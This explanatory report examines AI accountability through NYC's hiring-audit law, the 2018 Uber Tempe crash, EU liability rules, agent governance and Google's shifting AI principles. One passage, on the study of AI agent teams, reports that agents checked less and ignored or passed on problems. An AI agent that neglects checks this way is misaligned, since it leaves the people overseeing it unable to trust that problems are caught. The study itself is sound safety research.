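For tools that only score people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, it will interview no women.

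### Why a missing report does not prove a breach

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published a report.

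These low numbers do not measure how many employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven reasons the students might have found nothing, and the second column of the table shows how the law applies to each.

| Possible reason | Would the employer be in breach? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It uses a covered tool but does not know about the law | Yes |
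| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but withholds it to avoid legal risk | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends its notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, because the rules require a "clear and conspicuous" place |

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it has failed to. They contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Some of the 23 may well have been right. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

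The fifth and most troubling reason is that an employer may withhold its audit. Several auditors said in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 gives the EEOC, or a rejected applicant's lawyer, evidence to use against it. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines, and they cite a $365,000 settlement over software that rejected older applicants. That is less than the theoretical maximum fine, but an employer would reach the maximum only if the city caught it and fined it for every day of the year.

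### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on the work, partly because the city keeps no central collection of audits. They found 44 reports by 11 auditors, containing 116 separate audits, each of a tool for a particular job. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

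In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. All of these low ratios were for racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not for sex alone. Wright and colleagues had found only nine of 386 ratios below 0.80. The first result counts audits and the second counts ratios, so they conflict less than they seem to. A full audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations), so a small proportion of low ratios can affect many audits. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later sample.

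Many published ratios are unreliable because auditors did not know who the applicants were. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most of them. The city does not let auditors infer it, so they leave those applicants out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

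s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

In the example above, suppose the tool also assessed 100 applicants of unknown race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 84 ÷ 400, or 21%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 184 ÷ 400, or 46%. The rate for white applicants was 40%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.15, although the published ratio is 0.70.

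By this method, 70% of the ratios the researchers could check might be below 0.80. That is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Other problems come from the city's own rules:

- Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Tiny groups do give erratic results, but Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous people.
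- Employers that use the same tool may pool their data. A company's report may therefore contain very little about its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different companies, and thought it likely that JetBlue, Pfizer and others had published some of the same analyses.
- If there is too little real data, an auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no standards. Some auditors gave invented applicants random scores. Random scores will produce similar rates for every group in a large enough sample, whatever the tool does to real people.

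Some employers and vendors nevertheless presented their audits as evidence that their tools were unbiased. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no bias influenced its screening features, although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

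### How the city looked for violations

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the department's work up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

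According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, some of these concerned the auditors' independence and the data they had used. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and conducted the audits with the identical results. The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits, so the department's review did not cover employers that had published nothing.

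In Bovens's terms, the employer is the actor and the department is the forum, but the relation between them fails at several points. The employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. If it decides that the law does not, it publishes no audit and sends no notice, so candidates never learn that software scored them and don't know they have anything to complain about. In its guidance, the department makes this worse by asking people who complain for the tool's name and type, which someone who received no notice is unlikely to know.

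Even a well-informed candidate might not have reached the department. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% of the calls were never put through to the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

The department relied mainly on complaints. Wright and colleagues thought that the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. The department also made little use of the technical experts at the city's technology office, who had agreed to help.

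The department also does not judge discrimination claims. It refers them to the city's Commission on Human Rights, while the EEOC enforces federal discrimination law. The department checks whether an audit exists, and those two other agencies could act on a ratio of 0.70. They can read a published audit, but employers do not have to send it to them.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it lacked the resources to do much more than answer complaints. Its point about resources is fair. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had told the City Council in June that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed. The point about evidence is weak, because a department that seldom looks for violations and receives few complaints would see little evidence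 even if violations were widespread.

The city agency that enforces the law accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office and check that employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The changes should therefore help least with employers that neither publish audits nor attract complaints.

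### Enforcement in 2026

The department has had a more aggressive leader since January 2026. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. The early cases described in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) concern hotel fees, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charged illegal fees, not hiring software. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described enforcement of Local Law 144 as "quiet", but warned employers not to count on that continuing.

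This could change. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, adds that the department now has more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The extra staff would address the department's earlier objection to looking for violations itself. WilmerHale also advises companies to list the automated tools they use in employment decisions.

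The text of Local Law 144 has not become stricter. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, but it does not change the duties in the earlier law.

### The case for the law

Wright and colleagues criticize the law but also credit it with real effects. Employers that had never measured their software's results had to pause, record those results and discuss whether they needed the tool. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. It is unknown whether this change reduced discrimination, because employers do not have to audit the human recruiters who replace the software.

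Without the law, Gerchick and colleagues would have had far fewer audits to study, and the public would probably not know that so many tools had a ratio below 0.80. Their published list, along with Cornell's, then helped the Comptroller show how little the department had noticed. The transparency requirement thus helped hold the regulator, rather than an employer, to account. As with Amsterdam's bias tests, none of this required anyone to explain how a model worked.

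Other legislators have taken different lessons from New York. Connecticut drew on Local Law 144 for an act that takes effect in October 2027, but the act requires notices, not bias audits. Legislators also removed a provision that would have given people the main reasons for an adverse decision. The act allows courts to consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, so testing may help an employer defend itself. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

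Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit audits in a standard format to a public collection and to keep old audits available. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the output. These changes would work best together, because a public collection is of limited use while employers can exempt themselves from it.

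A smaller change would require every employer that uses scoring software to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why the law does not apply. The statement would take an employer very little effort, and the department could compare it with how the employer uses the tool.

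## Who was held responsible for the 2018 Uber self-driving car death

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators had a log of what the car detected, video of the person in the driver's seat and help from Uber's engineers, so they could reconstruct the last six seconds before the crash almost completely. They had far more information than outsiders in New York, who seldom had enough to tell whether an employer had broken the hiring law. People still disagreed about who was to blame for Herzberg's death, and the only person convicted was the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez.

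### The last six seconds

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. The system classified each object around the car as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from how objects of that type usually move. But whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. It also did not account for pedestrians trying to cross the road away from a crosswalk.

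| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
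| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; recognised an emergency but held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | | Vasquez turned the wheel |

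Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but whenever the system reclassified her, it treated her as a new object with no record of her earlier movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian.

Uber defined an emergency as a collision that the car could avoid only by braking harder than 7 m/s², or by increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held back the brakes for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake at its permitted maximum only if that would avoid the collision entirely, and in this case it was too late to do so.

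By a rough calculation, removing the braking delay alone would have helped little. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and moving at 19.3 m/s. Uber limited how fast braking could increase to 5 m/s³, so if the car had begun braking immediately, its speed after *t* seconds would have been 19.3 − ½ × 5 × *t*², and it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³. With that setting and no delay, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph.

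The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the death, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

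Vasquez's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Video shows that she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the tablet Uber had mounted on the dashboard, but the tablet recorded no interaction. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

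### The causes the NTSB identified

The board named one probable cause and several contributing factors:

- **The operator:** The probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her.
- **The company:** Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The board attributed all three to a poor safety culture.
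- **The pedestrian:** Herzberg contributed by crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- **The state:** Arizona's Department of Transportation contributed through insufficient oversight of testing.

The evidence against Uber was substantial. Its self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators often encountered people crossing away from crosswalks and were trained for this, but Uber's software did not account for it.

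Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a self-driving car with a person inside. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require such applications, and that the federal road safety regulator make companies' voluntary safety assessments compulsory.

The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, so "probable cause" does not mean "most to blame". Federal law also bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, argues that the board contradicted itself by explaining how badly people supervise self-driving cars and then naming the supervisor's failure as the cause. The criticism has some force, but the board had evidence of more than a lapse in attention, since Vasquez's phone was already streaming when she reached the public road.

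### What happened in the courts

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash. According to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), the daughter put the amount in the low millions, and Uber later settled with Herzberg's parents and son too. Fortune (2018) pointed out that by avoiding a lawsuit, the company also avoided a court precedent on liability for self-driving cars. The family later sued the state of Arizona, and KTAR, a Phoenix broadcaster, reports that they called its oversight insufficient.

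Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, referred the criminal case to Yavapai County because of a conflict of interest, as it had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber (Jones Day, *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash*, 2019). In March 2019, the Yavapai prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The prosecutor's letter also recommended that Tempe police investigate the operator further (Shepardson and Somerville, *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*, 2019).

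Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that at the hearing her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

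No court ever compared Vasquez's share of the blame with Uber's. The criminal case was only about whether Vasquez had committed one crime, and the guilty plea meant that no jury heard the evidence. Gizmodo's *Human Pleads Guilty in First Ever Self-Driving Pedestrian Death* nevertheless treated the plea as an answer to the long debate over who was to blame.

Each forum met only part of Bovens's definition of accountability. The NTSB obtained a full explanation but could not punish anyone. The criminal court had that power but accepted a negotiated plea, and the settlements kept the family's claims against Uber out of the civil courts.

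Uber did face other consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its tests, and the company closed its Tempe operation and dismissed nearly 300 people there. But Wired reports that a month after the prosecutor cleared Uber, its self-driving division received a $1 billion investment.

### Whether there was a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that nobody programmed and its maker cannot predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

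The Tempe crash fits this theory poorly. No engineer could have predicted the exact sequence in which the system would misclassify Herzberg, but people had decided that the system would discard her earlier positions, delay braking and run without the Volvo's own protection. They also expected the system to make mistakes, which is why they put an operator in the car. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to its report that events were "predictable except for the exact time and place".

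Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp go further in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) and deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, no one may be to blame for harm caused by a machine, as in an accident that happens despite reasonable precautions. Otherwise, the people who designed, built or regulated the machine are indirectly to blame for letting it impose an unacceptable risk, even if they did not foresee the particular victim.

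This objection is convincing for Tempe, where Uber chose to test an unfinished system on public roads and then removed several safeguards. It is less convincing when nobody can estimate the risk beforehand. Uber could have learned how often people crossed a route that its cars had driven 50,000 times, but a company that releases a general-purpose AI system may have little idea what users will ask the system to do. Releasing it could still be reckless, but it is harder to say how much caution would have been enough.

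Even if somebody at Uber was to blame, a court would still have to find out who, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts how the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this idea to software in 1996. She listed three other barriers to accountability: the acceptance of bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it.

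In the Tempe case, engineers wrote the rules for predicting paths, managers removed the second operator and supervisors seldom checked the video. The NTSB described these decisions in detail but mostly did not say who had made them. Wired reports that five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, urged executives and lawyers to put a second operator back in every car. Another insider later phoned the police because he feared that Vasquez would take too much of the blame. He described Uber as "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility".

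The prosecutor decided against criminal charges for Uber as an organisation, and no executive was charged. The authorities then judged one employee on her own contribution. Bovens considered judging people on their own contributions the fairest approach, but it is fair only if the authorities judge the other contributors in the same way.

### The operator as a crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society institute, anticipated much of this outcome. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming the nearest human similarly protects the technology's reputation.

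Her historical examples come from nuclear power and aviation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, journalists blamed human error in headlines. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed and killed 228 people after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. American journalists focused on the pilots. Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that aircraft.

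Elish accepts that operators made mistakes in both cases, but she objects that they received more of the blame than their control over the system justified.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. People blamed the manufacturer instead of the technicians. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the software. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mostly right after a well-publicised accident. In Tempe, the police chief told a newspaper the day after the crash that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the operator.

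The theory fits Vasquez less well than it fits the pilots or the plant operators. Faulty or missing readings had confused them, while she had a clear view of the road and was breaking a rule she knew. Flavio Beltran, a former Uber operator fired for taking a photo at work, told Wired that her conduct was far worse than his.

But Uber had given her a job that people do badly. The NTSB found that humans are very poor at monitoring automated systems, and that operators are more likely to stop paying attention when a system is more reliable. Experiments on AI advice have found a similar over-reliance. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times, and in the 39 minutes before the crash the car prompted her to take over only once. Uber also knew phones were a problem, having caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the preceding year. Beltran and another dismissed operator said they would never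 have taken their photos with a colleague in the car.

Vasquez could deserve her conviction without Uber being any less to blame. Elish's concept is most useful here for describing how blame was distributed. The person with the least power to redesign the system was the only one a court convicted over the crash.

### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argue that the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four gaps, which the Tempe crash illustrates to different degrees.

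| Gap | What is missing | In Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame for the harm | A small gap in principle, since the operator and the company both made avoidable mistakes |
| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain what they and the system did | Small after the crash, when engineers reconstructed the failure; larger in the car, where the operator got no early alert |
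| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can obtain from public bodies | Large before the crash, when Arizona reviewed no safety plan; smaller after the NTSB published its findings |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties beforehand and are able and motivated to carry them out | Large, because Uber had no dedicated safety manager and rarely checked on its operators |

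The conviction settled little about who was responsible because it dealt only with Vasquez's culpability. The largest gap was in active responsibility, which Uber's managers had long before she got into the car.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to narrow the gaps through "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. The system must respond to morally relevant reasons, and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand both its capabilities and their own responsibility for it. Uber's software failed the first condition because it made no allowance for people crossing the road, and the need to avoid them is an obvious moral reason. Uber relied on its operators to meet the second condition. It had trained Vasquez on the system's limits, but this did not keep her watching the road.

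### The school in Minab

A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in the war that began on 28 February 2026 shows how much these theories depend on facts. Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), gives a death toll of about 120 children and describes the US military's use of Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that includes AI. Press accounts based on US officials attribute the strike to old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

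The companies have said little that would settle the matter. Palantir says nothing shows its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Next Web wrote in June 2026 that Maven was reportedly using Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

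Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell whether an AI system contributed to the Minab strike, or whether the person who made the final decision had the time and information to question a target. By contrast, the NTSB published a detailed account of the Tempe crash after 20 months, which anyone can use to argue about what Vasquez or Uber should have done. Vasquez was also supposed to make the final decision, but her presence alone showed very little about how much control she had.

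### Liability law in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

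This reduces Matthias's problem in law, because a manufacturer can be liable for behaviour it did not intend or foresee. But in most cases, a manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

The directive also helps people who cannot explain how a product failed. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but the case is so complex that proving them would be excessively difficult. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. The company can rebut the presumption, so it now has a financial reason to be able to explain its own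 model.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help the loan applicant whom a bank refused because of a stranger's missed payment. Discrimination alone is not enough for a claim either. Products that companies put on the market before the deadline stay under the 1985 rules.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's breach of a relevant duty, such as one in the AI Act, led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. Claims outside product liability therefore still depend largely on national law, alongside EU rights such as compensation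 under the GDPR.

### Who answers for AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or changing software, with little supervision. Many have a person nominally in charge who seldom needs to intervene, as Uber's test car did.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It holds people and organisations responsible for agents. It says companies should limit in advance what an agent can do, divide duties clearly among their own teams and outside suppliers, and decide which actions need a person's approval, such as irreversible ones. The framework also warns about automation bias and tells companies to check that human oversight works. Without those checks, a person who approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day could be in much the same position as Vasquez.

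Responsibility can also become diffuse among AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) investigated why several AI agents working together can behave less safely than one agent alone. On software and consulting tasks, diffusion of responsibility explained much of the difference. Agents in teams checked less and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on. Letting the agents discuss their work in a group chat or criticise one another did not reliably help. Teams behaved more safely when one agent was named safety lead or when a coordinating agent issued a safety specification.

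A safety lead of this kind is responsible only in the sense that it was assigned a task in advance. An agent cannot pay damages or appear in court, so a company that appoints one still needs a person who answers for the team's work. The result also suggests that adding another observer is not enough unless each one has a definite job. Uber made a similar arrangement when it resumed testing in December 2018. It put two operators in each car, and the one in the driver's seat had only to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

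## How companies apply their own AI principles

Many technology companies publish principles for what they will and will not do with AI. These principles commit a company in advance, but the company also interprets them and can change them. Google is the best-documented example. Its employees have done more than anyone else to hold it to its principles, and they had less success in 2026 than in 2018. Studies of the wider industry show that companies now do much more of the work their principles call for, but the people responsible often lack the training, time or authority to do it well.

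### Google's principles of 2018

Google published its principles after a dispute with staff over its work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Digital Trends reports that more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop. Kelleher (2018) reports in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that dozens resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract.

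Days later, on 7 June 2018, chief executive Sundar Pichai published seven principles. Google called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and affect its business decisions. Under the principle on accountability, it promised "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal", but did not say who would hear an appeal. It also listed four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

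- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose or implementation is to injure people
- surveillance that breaks international norms
- technologies with a purpose that conflicts with established principles of international law and human rights

The exclusion of weapons was the clearest of the four. The exclusion for overall harm left Google to weigh the benefits and risks itself. The company said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It also said it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned.

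CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai had not said how anyone would hold the company accountable for following the principles. In Bovens's terms, Google was an actor without a forum to answer to. Employees came closest to being that forum, since they could question managers, refuse work and resign, and had just helped to end a military contract.

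### The council that lasted nine days

In 2019 Google tried to complement its internal reviews with an outside council. Walker (2019) announced it on 26 March in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Time reports that Google asked the council's eight members for advice on subjects such as facial recognition and algorithmic bias.

Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter against a member of the company's AI ethics council, Kay Coles James, who was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism* reports that they objected to her views on transgender people, LGBTQ rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, saying it could not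 work as intended, and promised to find other ways to get outside opinions.

The council would have been a weak forum even if it had survived, because Google had chosen its members, asked them only for advice, and could end the arrangement at any time. The employees had objected to the choice of advisers, but once the council ended, nobody outside the company had a formal role in applying the principles.

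### Timnit Gebru's departure

One of the seven principles committed Google to scientific excellence, including open inquiry and integrity. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, left after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models. Developers were already using these models, the technology behind today's chatbots, to improve search engines.

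Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had shared the paper one day before its deadline, although internal review takes two weeks (AI News, 2021). He also said the paper fell short of the company's standards, which Gebru and members of her team disputed (Fortune, 2020).

Dean wrote in an email, reproduced by Dice (2020), that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone consulted about the paper and giving her their exact feedback. He said Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru wrote in a post, quoted by TechTarget, that Dean had fired her over an email to colleagues. MIT Technology Review (2020) found the exact order of events unclear.

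More than 2,200 Google employees and about 3,100 other people signed a protest letter within days. They asked the company to support ethics research in line with its own AI principles (Kahn, 2020). The principles gave them a standard to cite, but no independent body could decide whether Google had met it. Google itself decided both whether its researchers could publish a paper critical of a technology it used and whether its review of that paper had been fair.

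### The 2025 revision

In February 2025 Google deleted the list of technologies it would not pursue. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Google now promises human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms, which are meant to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights.

James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, gave the reasons in a blog post, *Responsible AI*. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used. Governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks that companies could follow. There was also global competition for leadership in AI. They believed democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support goals including national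 security.

The first reason is partly convincing, because a company can rule out a use more easily when it builds a separate system for each customer than when it sells one model to everyone. But this does not explain why Google could no longer rule out building a weapon itself, or surveillance that violates international norms. The national security argument comes closer to explaining the change, although Manyika and Hassabis mentioned neither weapons nor the deleted list.

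Google did not need approval from anyone outside the company to revise its AI principles. By contrast, when the EU postponed parts of the AI Act, the Parliament and the Council had to vote and publish their reasons. Google kept its promise to weigh benefits against risks, which it had always judged for itself, and removed the exclusion that outsiders could most easily have used against it.

### The Pentagon contract of 2026

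Google made its next large military agreement under the new text in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of the company's AI researchers had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google signed the deal the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

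According to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Both parties agree that the models should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

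Lawyers and other experts said that the clause on surveillance and weapons does not bind the Pentagon (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Human oversight is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because people who review an AI system's recommendations often accept incorrect ones.

The 2018 principles might not have prevented this contract. A general-purpose model has no single main purpose, so Google could have argued that it was not supplying a weapon. But it would have had to argue this to employees who could quote a specific promise. Under the 2025 text, Google can say, as a spokesperson did in October, that it reviews such contracts against its AI principles. The military work is classified, so outsiders cannot compare the review's result with what the Pentagon does.

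About 1,000 employees signed the letter, but the contract stayed in place. Nolan's interviewees gave several reasons why staff had less influence than in 2018. Layoffs had made them easier to replace, and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. Competitors such as OpenAI had accepted similar terms. After Anthropic refused them, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and told defence contractors to stop using its products.

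Some employees have tried other ways to influence their employers. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's UK staff began a campaign in May for what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori, who had joined to work on electricity grids, resigned in October over the company's work with the US and Israeli militaries.

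Liguori told the BBC that her contract barred her from ever criticising Google and that colleagues feared retaliation. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews, also includes Google's reply that staff can raise concerns safely and that its policies prohibit retaliation. If Liguori is right, the people best placed to notice when Google breaks its principles are under pressure not to say so.

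### What 161 studies found inside companies
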